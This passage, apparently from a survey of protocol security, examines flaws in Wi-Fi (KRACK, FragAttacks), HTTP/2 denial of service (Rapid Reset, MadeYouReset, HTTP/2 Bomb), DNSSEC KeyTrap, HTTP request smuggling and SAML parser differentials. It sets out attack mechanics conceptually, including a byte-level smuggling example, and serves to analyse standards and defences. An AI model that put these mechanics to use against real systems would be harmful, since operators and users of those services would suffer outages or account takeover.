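Vanhoef and Piessens proposed repairs in 2017 with only informal arguments that they would work, and IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 they published variants of the attack that got past both their own repairs and IEEE's. Some used a power-saving feature that lets a client tell the access point it is going to sleep, miss any changes of the group key, and receive the current key when it wakes. This gave an attacker another way to make a client reinstall a key.

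Cremers and colleagues then modelled the protocol in Tamarin, which Cremers had already used on a draft of TLS 1.3. Their model includes the four-message handshake, the group key handshake, sleep mode and packet encryption. Tamarin's usual assumption of perfect encryption would have hidden KRACK again, so the team added a rule: an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and packet number learns the key. This rule gives the attacker more power than he has in reality, so a proof that holds under it also covers weaker attackers. Without the repairs, the model reproduced the KRACK attacks.

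With two rules in place, Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret and that the four-message handshake authenticates both sides:

- a client must not change a key's packet number while that key is installed;
- a client must delete the group key before it goes to sleep.

The proof consists of about 70 intermediate and final results. Tamarin proved all but three of them automatically, in about two hours on an eight-core computer, and the other three required guidance. The hardest part was showing that packet numbers never repeat, which earlier analyses had ignored.

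Both rules apply only to the client, so an updated phone was safe from the main attack even with an old router. The repairs to TLS renegotiation and the triple handshake, by contrast, worked only if both ends supported them. A client can still confirm a repeated third message, so the handshake recovers from lost messages as before.

The proof leaves open one question about the protocol itself, which is whether an attacker can make a patched client reinstall a group key and accept replayed broadcasts. Cremers and colleagues found no way to do this, but they did not prove it impossible. The proof also excludes coding mistakes and the rest of the Wi-Fi standard, which runs to more than 3,000 pages.

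### FragAttacks

The next design flaws were in that excluded part. In May 2021 Vanhoef published three, along with a larger number of coding mistakes, under the name FragAttacks. They affected every Wi-Fi security protocol from WEP to WPA3, the successor to WPA2. His paper *Fragment and Forge* reports that all of the more than 75 devices he tested were vulnerable to at least one attack.

The first design flaw concerns aggregation, in which a device joins several small packets into one larger frame to save time. A flag in the frame's header shows whether the frame holds one packet or several. The contents are encrypted, but the integrity check does not cover the flag by default. An attacker gets the victim to load something from his server, such as an image, so that he controls part of what the access point encrypts and sends. He then flips the flag in transit. The victim's device decrypts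 the contents correctly but reads them as several packets. It discards the first as meaningless and processes the second, a complete packet that the attacker hid in the data. Vanhoef used this to make phones and computers switch to a DNS server he controlled, which let him redirect their traffic.

Members of the IEEE group had noticed the unprotected flag in 2007, while writing the amendment that introduced this kind of aggregation. One remarked that it was "hard to see how this can be exploited". Many products already followed the draft, so the group made protection of the flag an optional feature that devices could advertise. According to Vanhoef's website, FragAttacks (2021), none of the devices he tested in 2020 supported it. In practice, those devices were as vulnerable as if the standard had required the flaw.

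The other two flaws concern fragmentation, which splits a large frame into pieces. All the pieces of a frame should use the same key, but the standard does not require the receiver to check this. An attacker can mix pieces encrypted under an old and a new session key and extract some of the victim's data. The standard also does not require a device to discard leftover pieces when a client disconnects. On a shared network such as eduroam, which universities use, an attacker can leave a piece in the access point's memory, which the access point then joins to the next user's data. A manufacturer could prevent either attack and still conform to the standard, but here too a device that did only what the standard required was vulnerable. Both attacks need conditions that are rare in practice.

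The coding mistakes were easier to exploit. Vanhoef tested four home routers for one of these mistakes, and two accepted any unencrypted frame, even on a protected network. Many devices did not check that all the pieces belonged to the same frame, although the standard requires them to reject pieces with non-consecutive packet numbers. Such mistakes are flaws in the products, but so many teams had made the same ones that switching brands gave little protection. Vendors prepared updates during nine months of coordinated disclosure, compared with 14 weeks for the DNS patch of 2008.

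Vanhoef thinks the design flaws lasted so long partly because researchers did not regard aggregation and fragmentation as part of Wi-Fi's cryptography, and so never analysed them formally. Ordinary driver software also altered the test packets without warning, which could make a vulnerable device look secure.

### Network names and client isolation

In 2024 Héloïse Gollier and Vanhoef described SSID Confusion, an attack that works because the four-message handshake does not authenticate the network's name, or SSID. WPA2 home networks are not vulnerable, because both sides derive the master key from the password and the name, so a false name produces the wrong key. On most company and university networks, the key does not depend on the name. If a user's login works on two such networks, an attacker can connect the device to the less secure one while it shows the name of the other. Some VPN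 programs turn off on networks the user has marked as trusted, so the user may lose that protection too. The flaw is in the standard, which does not always require devices to authenticate the name.

AirSnitch, which researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and KU Leuven presented in 2026, is a set of attacks on client isolation. This feature stops users of the same network, such as hotel guests, from sending packets to one another. The Wi-Fi standard doesn't define it, so each manufacturer built its own version. Some versions fail because all clients hold the same group key, which one client can use to send another a packet that looks like a broadcast from the access point. Others block direct traffic at one network layer but allow it at another. Every router the researchers tested was vulnerable to at least one of the attacks. Most of the fault lies with the products, which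 did not provide the isolation their manufacturers promised. But the shared group key comes from the standard, and manufacturers had no common definition of isolation to build or test against.

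## Denial of service through required features of HTTP/2 and DNSSEC

A denial-of-service attack makes a service unavailable without reading or forging data. The simplest method is to send more traffic than the victim's connection can carry, but this takes a lot of bandwidth. An attacker needs less bandwidth if each message takes little work to send and a lot of work to process. If the standard tells receivers to act on such a message and sets no limit on the work, valid messages can cause an outage. Researchers have found such messages in DNSSEC and in HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange requests and pages.

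### Rapid Reset

HTTP/2 lets a client, such as a browser, send many requests at once over one connection. Each request and its response travel in a separate channel called a stream, and the server limits how many streams a client may have open, often to 100. The client can cancel a request by resetting its stream, for example when the user leaves the page.

A cancelled request stops counting towards the limit as soon as the client sends the cancellation. Akamai's *A Coordinated Response to MadeYouReset HTTP/2 Protocol Attacks* explains that the connection delivers messages in order, so the server always reads the cancellation before anything the client sent after it. The client can therefore send a new request straight after cancelling one without exceeding the limit. But the server may already have started on the cancelled request, perhaps by querying a database, and many servers can't stop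 such work immediately. An attacker can send 100 expensive requests, cancel them all, and repeat this without waiting for a reply.

If an attacker sends and immediately cancels 20,000 requests per second, and the server takes a tenth of a second to stop working on each one, the server has 2,000 requests in progress at any moment. That is twenty times its limit of 100, but the protocol's count never exceeds the limit because it excludes cancelled requests.

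Attackers were using this technique, called Rapid Reset, by August 2023. Google, Cloudflare and Amazon disclosed it together on 10 October, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare, Google and AWS Disclose HTTP/2 Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023). Google reported a peak of 398 million requests per second, seven and a half times the size of the record attack it had blocked the year before (Kiner and April, 2023). Cloudflare reported a peak of more than 201 million (*HTTP/2 Zero-Day vulnerability results in record-breaking DDoS attacks*, 2023), and Amazon reported about 155 million.

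The three companies said that every modern web server was vulnerable, according to *‘Rapid Reset’ DDoS Attack Hits HTTP/2 Web Servers* (Shread, 2023). Some server developers disagreed. On the mailing list of the IETF's HTTP working group, Willy Tarreau, who develops the HAProxy server, argued that servers "can (and should)" count the requests they are actually working on. He said that Apache, Nginx and HAProxy already did this in their own ways and coped well. Kazuho Oku (2023) replied that h2o, the server he develops, had a similar limit but that cancelled requests could slip past it. When h2o forwarded requests to another server, a Rapid Reset attack made it open and immediately close a large number of connections.

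The HTTP/2 standard, RFC 9113, supports Tarreau. It warns that attackers can abuse the protocol's features and advises that implementations "SHOULD track the use of these features and set limits on their use" (quoted in *MadeYouReset*, Forster, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). In IETF standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason, unlike "MUST", which marks a requirement. A server could therefore conform without setting such limits, so conforming servers were vulnerable to Rapid Reset by default.

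A month after the disclosure, the draft *Using HTTP/3 Stream Limits in HTTP/2* (Thomson and Pardue, 2023) proposed adding a mechanism from HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol, to HTTP/2. In HTTP/3, a client that closes a stream does not automatically gain the right to open another. The server has to grant it, and can wait until it has finished the old work. HTTP/2 clients could choose whether to use the mechanism, and Thomson and Pardue conceded that an attacker could carry on as before. They hoped that if popular browsers adopted it, servers could treat clients without it more strictly. The draft expired in May 2024.

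### MadeYouReset

Some servers countered Rapid Reset by counting the cancellations each client sent. In August 2025 Gal Bar Nahum, Anat Bremler-Barr and Yaniv Harel of Tel Aviv University published MadeYouReset, which evades that count by making the server cancel the request. The client sends a normal request, then an invalid control message on the same stream. RFC 9113 requires the server to respond to such errors by resetting the stream. The request then no longer counts towards the limit on concurrent requests, so the client can send another while the server may still be working on the old one.

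According to the researchers in The Hacker News' *New HTTP/2 'MadeYouReset' Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker can send many thousands of requests this way, and some servers run out of memory and crash. Akamai's server was unaffected because its defence against Rapid Reset did more than count the client's cancellations. Cloudflare had also strengthened its defences after a group of HTTP/2 flaws in 2019 and again in 2023. Forster and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, report that few implementations were vulnerable and credit both the Rapid Reset repairs and the standard's advice on limits. Akamai reported no live attacks.

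The standard required the reset, so conforming servers were also vulnerable to this attack by default. However, it didn't require them to keep accepting requests from a client that kept causing errors. Implementation diversity helped because teams had repaired Rapid Reset differently, and only some of the repairs were too narrow to stop this attack.

### HTTP/2 attacks in 2026

In June 2026 the security company Calif published HTTP/2 Bomb, an attack on five widely used servers in their default settings. *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* (Luong, Phan and Lam, 2026) credits OpenAI's coding agent Codex with combining two techniques that had been public for about a decade.

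One technique abuses HPACK, the compression scheme for HTTP/2 headers. A client can store a header in a shared table once and then refer to it with a single byte, and the server makes a new copy in memory for each reference. Servers already limited the total size of the decoded headers, so the attacker stores an almost empty header and refers to it thousands of times. The copies contain little text, but the server also needs memory to keep track of each one. Apache and Envoy limited the number of headers too, but they did not count the pieces of a cookie header, which the standard lets a client split up.

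The other technique keeps the server from freeing that memory. An HTTP/2 client can limit how much response data the server may send. The attacker sets this limit to zero so that the server can't finish its response, then raises it one byte at a time to keep resetting the server's timeout. In Calif's tests, each byte the attacker sent took up about 70 bytes of memory on nginx, 4,000 on Apache and 5,700 on Envoy. One client filled 32 gigabytes on Apache in 18 seconds.

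Calif reported the flaw to the nginx developers in April, and the next day they released a limit on the number of headers. Apache's developers fixed the flaw on 27 May, the day they heard of it. Calif's researchers found that an AI model could work out the attack from the public fixes, which is how they discovered that Microsoft IIS, Envoy and Cloudflare's Pingora were also vulnerable. They published while those three still had no patch. When separate teams share a flaw, the first public fix can expose those that haven't patched. The DNS vendors avoided this problem in 2008 by releasing their patches together.

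Okta's *HTTP2Crash* (August 2026) describes an attack that uses only the zero allowance. The client requests many large files and never lets the server send them. If the server has no limit of its own, the responses pile up in memory. In Okta's tests, closing the connection released so much data at once that processor and disk activity surged. RFC 9113 permits a zero allowance and does not require a memory limit or a timeout for responses that the server can't send.

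HTTP/3 leaves much of its stream management to QUIC, the protocol beneath it. At the time of MadeYouReset, Akamai had not had a vulnerability specific to HTTP/3. Marten Seemann, who helped standardise QUIC, had found possible attacks on how QUIC checks network paths and identifies connections. Developers of separate implementations checked their defences or prepared patches before the attacks were announced.

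### KeyTrap

DNSSEC protects DNS against forged replies, but checking signatures takes far more work than reading an unsigned record. A domain can have several keys at once, for instance while its owner is replacing one. Each signature therefore carries a key tag, a 16-bit number calculated from the key by simple addition, to help the resolver pick the right key. Different keys can have the same tag, as noted in the standard.

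Under RFC 4035, a resolver MUST try every matching key until one validates the signature or none is left. RFC 6840 adds that it SHOULD try every signature before rejecting a record. The designers wanted a lookup to succeed if any key and signature were good, in keeping with Postel's principle that programs should be liberal in what they accept.

In the KeyTrap attack, an attacker publishes n keys with the same tag and m invalid signatures, and the resolver makes n × m checks before it gives up. Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024), who named the attack in *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, fitted 582 keys and 340 signatures into a single DNS response, which gives 197,880 checks. PowerDNS needed about 0.92 milliseconds per check in their tests, so the response should occupy it for about three minutes.

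The attacker needs a signed domain and a way to make the resolver look up a name in it, such as an email containing an image address. The attacker generates keys until enough of them share a tag, and can fill the signatures with meaningless data because they are meant to fail validation.

Heftrig and colleagues ran each resolver on a single processor core, sent it one such response, and measured how long it stopped answering other users.

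| Resolver | Stall from one response |
| --- | --- |
| BIND 9 | 58,632 seconds (over 16 hours) |
| Unbound | 1,014 seconds (about 17 minutes) |
| Akamai CacheServe | 186 seconds |
| Stubby | 184 seconds |
| PowerDNS | 170 seconds |
| Windows Server 2022 | 131 seconds |
| Knot | 51 seconds |

Every validating resolver tested was vulnerable, and Cloudflare, Google, OpenDNS and Quad9 confirmed that their public services were too. The large differences in the table came from how the programs were implemented. BIND searched the whole list of keys again each time it needed the next one. Unbound repeated the lookup five times after the first failure. Knot had room for only 126 keys, which shortened the stall, but its developers considered the limit a bug and corrected it in the patched version.

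A resolver that runs several threads in parallel could keep answering some users after one attack. The researchers therefore sent a four-thread Unbound server a batch of 13 requests every 90 seconds, and it lost 99.999 per cent of legitimate lookups during the two-hour test. In December 2023 about 31 per cent of web users relied on validating resolvers.

The requirement to try every key dates from 1999, and BIND had implemented it since 2000. *Until recently, all DNS software and services were apparently vulnerable*, published by the Dutch domain registry SIDN, says that Dex Bleeker described the same problem in 2019. His keys increased a resolver's load but did not stop the resolver, and vendors did not issue patches. *LAPRAD* (2025) reports that a GPT model rediscovered KeyTrap in seven prompts after the researchers gave it a different DNS attack as an example. This is weak evidence that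 a model could have found the flaw first, because KeyTrap had been public since February 2024 and may have been in the model's training data.

### Four rounds of patches

Heftrig and colleagues disclosed KeyTrap on 2 November 2023 to a private group that grew to 31 participants, including software vendors, operators and IETF experts. The vendors wanted small changes they could test quickly, but the researchers kept finding ways around those changes.

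1. Akamai, Unbound and BIND limited the number of failed signature checks per lookup. Akamai allowed 32. The researchers spread the work over many lookups, and 150 requests per second stalled Akamai's resolver.
2. BIND had chosen the strictest limit and gave up after a single failure. The researchers switched to the hashes that link a domain's keys to its parent domain. With 1,357 keys and 1,357 hashes, each request needed about 1.8 million calculations, none of which counted as a failed signature. Ten requests per second made BIND lose more than 72 per cent of legitimate lookups.
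3. Akamai also limited the number of keys with the same tag to four, which stopped the hash attack. The researchers then sent 313 small sets of records, each with a valid signature. Nothing failed, so the limit on failures never applied, and four requests per second blocked more than 90 per cent of legitimate lookups.
4. Akamai kept the limit of four keys, allowed 16 failures, and capped the total number of checks at eight for the type of request used in the third attack. Its resolver then lost no legitimate lookups at more than ten attack requests per second.

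The limit of four keys caused little disruption. Among the million most popular domains, the researchers found only two with colliding keys, and neither had more than two keys with the same tag. Attacks still caused some extra load, with one attack request to a patched Unbound server displacing about eight ordinary requests.

ISC, which maintains BIND, found a second flaw, CVE-2023-50868, while testing its KeyTrap patches. DNSSEC can prove that a name does not exist by using signed records that contain hashes of existing names. The resolver hashes the requested name and its parent names to find the closest one that exists. The domain's owner sets how many times each hash is repeated, and an attacker can also request names with many parts, so the resolver's work grows with the number of repetitions multiplied by the number of parts. ISC's *BIND 9 Security Release and Multi-Vendor Vulnerability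 Handling* estimates that this made the attack about 125 times more effective than people had thought possible.

Recent versions of BIND already capped the repetitions at 150, so an attacker needed hundreds of queries per second. ISC had also moved signature checking to separate threads, so an attack that got past every other limit could use only about half of the machine's processing capacity.

### Is unlimited work a flaw in the standard?

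The KeyTrap researchers blame the DNSSEC standard for the flaw. In APNIC's *KeyTrap algorithmic complexity attacks exploit fundamental design flaw in DNSSEC* (2024), one of them argues that the flaw comes from mandatory requirements, so every patched resolver violates the standard. SIDN agrees and considers the developers "in no way to blame".

ISC calls KeyTrap "an implementation problem in several DNSSEC validators". It accepts that the DNSSEC standards lacked an explicit warning, but also blames developers for a lack of imagination and for ignoring old advice. The original DNS specification of 1987 made limiting the work a request could cause the first priority for resolver designers. ISC adds that the protocol's designers left out fixed limits on purpose. If they had allowed only two aliases in a chain, nobody could have built today's content delivery networks, which store copies of websites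 around the world and use aliases to direct users to them. ISC was partly judging its own product, BIND, but it called BIND's old arrangement of threads a design flaw.

The wording of the rules partly supports each side. The rules said that resolvers MUST try every matching key, and general advice from 1987 does not cancel a later, specific requirement. They said only that resolvers SHOULD try every signature. A conforming resolver could therefore have checked one signature per record, which would have reduced the 197,880 checks to 582 and PowerDNS's work from three minutes to about half a second. But when Heftrig and colleagues attacked Unbound with 582 keys and one signature, ten requests per second still blocked more than 99 per cent of legitimate lookups. Resolvers that followed both rules were vulnerable to the full attack, and no conforming resolver could cap the work in the one-signature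 attack.

Luong and colleagues blame the HPACK standard for HTTP/2 Bomb, concluding that if five independent teams read its section on memory and still ship the same kind of bug, "the defect is in the spec". Shared bugs can't establish this by themselves, since the programmers in the 1986 experiment also made the same mistakes under requirements that were probably sound. Better evidence is that the section treats limiting the size of the shared table as the answer to memory exhaustion, while the attack needs only one small entry in that table. One of the two discoverers of CRIME, a 2012 attack on compressed headers, reviewed HPACK for Google and admits that he was too focused on preventing CRIME to think of this problem. Servers were vulnerable only by default, since they were still free to limit the number of headers and how long a stalled stream could last.

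### Limits that no standard sets

ISC maintains that developers can fix such attacks without changing the fundamentals of DNS, and the KeyTrap patches did prevent outages. The researchers reply that complete protection requires revising DNSSEC. By November 2026 the IETF had not set common limits. *Collision Free Keytags for DNSSEC* (Andrews, Huque and Thessalonikefs, 2025) proposed changing the protocol and how domain owners generate keys so that tags would no longer collide, but the draft expired that September.

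In *Upper limit values for DNS*, Fujiwara and Thessalonikefs (2026) list the limits that developers have already built into DNS software. Their draft is informational and not binding, but they hope it will lead to agreed recommendations. By default, BIND allows 16 signature checks and one failure per lookup, while Unbound allows 32 checks per query. If three signatures fail before a valid one, BIND rejects the record but Unbound can accept it. Under RFC 4035 and RFC 6840, both programs would keep checking signatures.

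Philip Homburg complained on the IETF's DNS mailing list in July 2025 that resolvers set "random limits that seem to work most of the time" and that people who publish domains mostly don't know them. Libor (2024) had asked for documented limits so that signed domains would not fail unexpectedly. Yorgos Thessalonikefs (2025), who works on Unbound, wants resolver developers to adopt common limits on an agreed date. He expects developers would then spend less time on new attacks and on complaints that another resolver accepts a domain theirs rejects.

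New attacks have continued to exploit processing that has no limit. Fujiwara and Thessalonikefs mention ReTrap, a follow-up family of DNSSEC flaws that also overload the processor. In July 2026, ISC fixed a flaw that made BIND check signatures it did not need, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *回避策なし、「BIND 9」に高深刻度7件の脆弱性 DNSキャッシュ汚染やDoSの恐れ* (2026). A malicious server could use up the resolver's processing time by sending many valid but unnecessary signatures, much as in the third round of the KeyTrap patches.

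Unbound had a different kind of DNSSEC flaw in September 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Unbound DNSSEC Validator Flaw Could Allow RCE* (2026), a malicious domain could make the program write past the end of a block of memory, which might let an attacker run code on the server. That is potentially worse than a stall, but the flaw was a coding mistake in Unbound, so its developers could fix it in version 1.26.1 without changes to other vendors' resolvers.

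## Ambiguous specifications and parsers that disagree

KeyTrap stalled every validating resolver that researchers tested because the resolvers all followed the same rule. An ambiguous specification instead leads careful teams to write programs that behave differently. Most of these differences are harmless while each program works alone, but they become dangerous when a message passes through two programs in turn and the second acts on something the first did not detect. A parser turns incoming bytes into fields a program can use, and a parser differential occurs when two programs read the same input differently.

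When a specification is ambiguous, implementation diversity gives an attacker more potential disagreements to exploit. With n parsers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair may disagree. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) compared 11 deployed parsers for tool calls, the structured requests through which an AI agent runs other software. In 43 of the 55 pairs, the two parsers read at least one test input differently. They differed over which copy of a repeated field to keep and which names count as the same field. The standard for JSON, a common text format for such requests, recommends unique field names but does not require them. Any one system is exposed only to disagreements between the parsers in its own chain, but an attacker who can choose among many systems needs only one with an exploitable pair.

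A specification can also omit a case. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes a mobile-network message that names a data session that is no longer active. The specification has no rule for this situation. One open-source implementation, OpenAirInterface, releases a session, while another, srsRAN, disconnects the device.

### One message with two lengths

Large websites usually put a front server, or reverse proxy, between their visitors and the back server that runs the site. The front server blocks forbidden requests, answers some others from stored copies and forwards the rest. To save time, it sends many visitors' requests to the back server over one connection, one after another. HTTP/1.1 puts no marker between requests, so the back server must use each request's stated length to find where the next one begins.

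PortSwigger's *HTTP request smuggling* traces most request smuggling attacks to HTTP/1.1's two ways of stating the length of a request body. The Content-Length header gives the number of bytes in the body. The Transfer-Encoding header can instead specify that the body comes in chunks, each preceded by its size, with a chunk of size zero at the end. Chunks are useful when the sender does not know the total size in advance.

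A server test called *CL-TE-BOTH* sends a harmless message with both a Content-Length and a Transfer-Encoding header. Its body is the text "hello-bananas" in a single chunk, whose size of 13 bytes is written as D in hexadecimal. With the chunk sizes and two-byte line breaks, the body is 23 bytes long. Content-Length is also 23, so both readings end at the same place. If the sender raises Content-Length to 30 and adds "goodbye" after the chunks, a front server that goes by Content-Length includes those seven letters in the message, while a back server that goes by the chunks ends the message before them.

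| Bytes | Content | Front server | Back server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | D, line break | Body | A chunk of 13 bytes follows |
| 4–18 | hello-bananas, line break | Body | The chunk |
| 19–23 | 0, two line breaks | Body | End of the request |
| 24–30 | goodbye | Body | Start of the next request |

The front server forwards all 30 bytes as one request. The back server ends the request after 23 bytes, treats the remaining seven, "goodbye", as the start of another request, and waits for the rest. If the next visitor sends a valid GET request, the back server reads "goodbyeGET", does not recognise the command and returns an error to that visitor.

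In HTTP request smuggling, an attacker replaces "goodbye" with the beginning of his own request. *The HTTP Garden* (2024), which tested HTTP/1.1 servers against one another, describes the consequences. The smuggled request bypasses the front server's access rules because that server did not parse it as a separate request. A cache may store the response under the wrong address, and visitors may receive responses meant for other people.

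### What the standard requires

*RFC 9112* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the current HTTP/1.1 standard, forbids senders to use both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding in one message. A server that receives both may reject the message or process it by the chunks, which take precedence over Content-Length. Either way, it must then close the connection so that leftover bytes cannot become part of another user's request. A proxy must remove Content-Length before forwarding the message. The front server in the example therefore broke the standard, and two servers that followed it would have interpreted the message the same way.

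Parsers still disagree partly because of older programs. HTTP/1.0 had no chunked encoding, so a proxy that supports only HTTP/1.0 may rely on Content-Length. Some early HTTP/1.1 programs deliberately sent both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding so that the recipient could show a progress bar. For this reason, the standard ranks the two headers instead of treating them as incompatible.

While the IETF was revising the HTTP standard, Nottingham (2021) told its HTTP working group about a setup in which smuggling seemed possible even if the servers followed the requirements closely. The draft said only that a message with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding headers "ought to be handled as an error", and Nottingham asked whether to make this a firm requirement. Tarreau (2021), HAProxy's chief maintainer, doubted that this was either necessary or sufficient, because the problem came mainly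 from outdated HTTP/1.0 proxies that no new rule could change. He proposed that servers always close the connection after such a message. The final text includes his proposal as a requirement and keeps the "ought" wording for error handling.

Teams have used this freedom differently. Dounin (2021) changed the nginx server to reject messages with both Content-Length and Transfer-Encoding headers, reasoning that only attackers were likely to send them. HAProxy drops Content-Length and closes the connection afterwards. Both choices are safe and conform to RFC 9112.

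Other permissions in the text are riskier. Header lines should end with a carriage return and a line feed, but a recipient may accept a line feed alone. A front server that accepts it and a back server that does not can disagree about where the headers end. Both servers conform, so the flaw is in the specification, and it appears only when the two programs are used together. Fielding and colleagues also permit lenient parsing of a request's first line, though they warn of a similar danger when each recipient "has its own unique interpretation of robustness".

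Readers can also misunderstand a requirement. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* records a query about a rule against forwarding a message with an invalid Content-Length. The rule could mean that a proxy must discard the message, or that it may forward the message without the invalid value. Nottingham confirmed the second reading.

### The argument for abandoning HTTP/1.1

James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, a maker of website security testing tools, argued in *HTTP/1.1 must die* (2025) that the weak boundary between requests is a design flaw and that six years of patching individual programs had failed to contain it. He and his collaborators had earned slightly over $350,000 in rewards for reporting such flaws. By his count, one flaw inside Cloudflare's network exposed more than 24 million websites to takeover. Another researcher had found it by accident while testing a single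 site, and Cloudflare fixed it within hours. A flaw inside Akamai's network took 65 days to resolve fully.

Kettle wants front servers to use HTTP/2 when forwarding requests to back servers, because HTTP/2 makes the length of a message unambiguous. Browsers can still connect to the front server over HTTP/1.1, since different users rarely share that connection. Many front servers accept HTTP/2 from browsers but convert each request to HTTP/1.1 before forwarding it. Kettle considers this worse than using HTTP/1.1 throughout, because the conversion adds another length that may conflict with the others. When he wrote, nginx, Akamai, Amazon's CloudFront and Fastly could not yet send HTTP/2 to a back server.

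He concedes that every attack in his paper exploited an implementation flaw, but argues that HTTP/1.1 turns small mistakes into serious ones. A HAProxy bug described by r3verii (2026) supports this argument. When HAProxy converted certain HTTP/3 requests to HTTP/1.1, it could forward a request that declared a body but contained none. The back-end server then took the missing bytes from the next user's request. This was a coding error and has since been fixed. But HTTP/2 keeps each request in its own stream, so the same error there should have affected only one request.

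In *What about http 1 must die?*, Amos Jeffries (2025), who works on the Squid proxy, called the paper a list of theoretical flaws that might occur in a badly designed program, and pointed out that obeying RFC 9112 prevents several of them. Calling the flaws theoretical is unfair, because Kettle and his collaborators demonstrated attacks on live websites and the companies paid for the reports. Jeffries still agreed that the time to stop sending HTTP/1.1 over networks was "fast approaching".

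On the IETF's mailing list, Sweet (2025) argued that only HTTP/1 proxies needed to be retired. Billions of printers and cameras accept direct connections, and they should not be vulnerable because no second server handles the request. Kettle's proposal already exempts such connections, so the two positions are closer than the title of Kettle's paper suggests. Demi Marie Obenour defended even the proxies, provided that each one works as a complete server joined to a separate client. Such a proxy would parse each request and write a new one from the result, instead of forwarding the sender's bytes. That should remove most conflicting headers, but the HAProxy bug shows that a proxy can still write the new request incorrectly.

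Nygren (2025), of Akamai, accepted that such flaws kept appearing even in heavily tested servers, but did not expect HTTP/1.1 to disappear soon. He proposed a defence that works within HTTP/1.1. Bishop (2026) has since developed it in *HTTP/1.1 Request Smuggling Defense using Cryptographic Message Binding*. The two servers share a key and use it to compute values that they attach to each request and response, so that they can detect when they are no longer at the same point in the exchange. Ben Schwartz of Meta objected that both servers need new software, and that sites still using HTTP/1.1 are often the ones that can't easily upgrade. The proposal was still a draft in July 2026. *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025) offers a different set of checks, which also require changes to servers. It found no existing defence that worked in general.

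### Two parsers in one library

Two parsers can also disagree inside a single program. Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) lets people log in to many websites through one identity provider, such as their employer's login service. The provider writes and signs an XML document that names the user. The user's browser delivers the document to the website, which has to verify the signature because the user could have changed the name.

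The signature covers the user's name only indirectly. The provider computes a hash of the statement about the user, puts the hash in a small block and signs the block. The website therefore has to make two checks:

- that the signature matches the block;
- that the hash in the block matches the statement.

ruby-saml, a library that handles SAML logins for websites written in the Ruby language, used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, for these checks. According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, published in March 2025, the library found the signed block with Nokogiri but read the hash with REXML. In a normal document, both parsers find the same block. A GitHub researcher and an outside researcher each discovered a way to write a document in which they find different ones. The library could then verify a genuine signature on one block and compare a forged statement with an unsigned hash from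 another. Both checks passed, although they had nothing to do with each other.

Anyone with one document signed by an organisation's identity provider, even one from an ordinary account, could therefore log in as any of the organisation's users. GitHub also found that GitLab, a software development platform, was exploitable.

The first report came on 4 November 2024, and eight days later the second flaw defeated the planned fix for the first. On 12 March 2025 the maintainer released a fixed version that kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken programs that depended on it. GitHub points out that two parsers would have been safe here if the library had taken the hash from the block whose signature it verified.

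No standard required ruby-saml to use two parsers, so this was an implementation flaw. GitHub also blames the standards for the two-step signature, and a format that separates the signature from the content it protects does make this mistake easier. But GitHub's suggestion that developers are probably better off disregarding the standards goes too far, because a website that ignored them could not read an identity provider's documents.

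### Liberal and strict receivers

In 1980, Jon Postel, who edited many of the early internet standards, gave programmers a rule: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". The rule suited a network of unfinished standards and unreliable programs, where a receiver that rejected every irregular message could have communicated with few others. Tolerance still matters when a protocol has to be extended. TLS, for example, ran into trouble because some servers rejected unknown hello fields.

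In RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Internet Architecture Board, 2023), Martin Thomson and David Schinazi criticise broad readings of Postel's principle. If a receiver quietly accepts a faulty message, the sender's developers don't learn of the fault. Other programs come to rely on the fault, and new ones have to copy it to be compatible, so the standard no longer describes what programs do. Thomson and Schinazi prefer a visible error to a guess about what the sender meant, and they want people to keep maintaining a protocol after publication by reporting faults and correcting the text.

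Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus reached a similar position through formal language theory, in an approach called language-theoretic security. They treat a protocol's valid messages as a language with an exact grammar. In their view, a program should check a whole message against that grammar before any other part of the program acts on it.

The grammar should also be simple, because complexity limits what can be proved about two parsers. An algorithm can always decide whether two parsers accept exactly the same messages if the language is regular, meaning that a program can check it with a fixed amount of memory. No algorithm can decide this in every case for context-free grammars, which allow nesting to any depth. Designers who choose a complicated format may therefore have no general way to show that two implementations agree. Patterson and Sassaman, with Dan Kaminsky,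 had given a practical example of disagreement in 2010, showing that browsers and the companies issuing website certificates could read the same name differently.

Strict checking works where its drawbacks are acceptable. By default, Go's newer JSON library rejects repeated fields and accepts only exact field names. When it was also set to reject unknown fields in the study of tool-call parsers, it rejected every input in the group on which the other parsers had disagreed.

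The first company to parse requests strictly gets the complaints. Kettle reported a parsing discrepancy in Amazon's load balancer, a kind of front server, and learned that Amazon knew of it but would not change the default, because doing so would break some very old clients that send malformed requests. Customers can turn on stricter settings, but those who don't know about the settings remain exposed.

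The HTML standard defines how a browser should read even a badly malformed page, so browsers can all accept the same errors in the same way, without guessing. When a message passes through a chain of programs, it matters more that the programs agree on a rule than whether the rule is strict or lenient, though rejecting malformed messages is usually easier to specify and test.

### Clearer text and shared errors

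Either rule makes all conforming programs behave the same way on the point it settles, so if the rule is wrong, they all fail together. Kettle's remedy carries this risk. HTTP/2 removed the ambiguity about message length, but its precise rules on cancelled requests made Rapid Reset possible across many independent servers. The tradeoff still seems worthwhile for most websites, because Rapid Reset causes an outage, while request smuggling can give an attacker control of other people's accounts.

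Shared errors are also harder to find. *Chai* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that gives the same certificate or login token to several libraries and looks for disagreements. It can expose an ambiguity that makes each library's behavior "defensible in isolation", but it misses errors that all the libraries share, as does comparison testing of compilers.

*VUPER* (2026) takes the other approach, with a formally verified parser for UPER, a compact message encoding defined in the standard X.691. Using this parser as a reference exposed flaws in existing parsers that a search based on their consensus would have missed, including a lack of checks on the size of numbers and the length of lists. However, as with the gold program in the 1986 experiment, errors in the specification can carry over to the reference.

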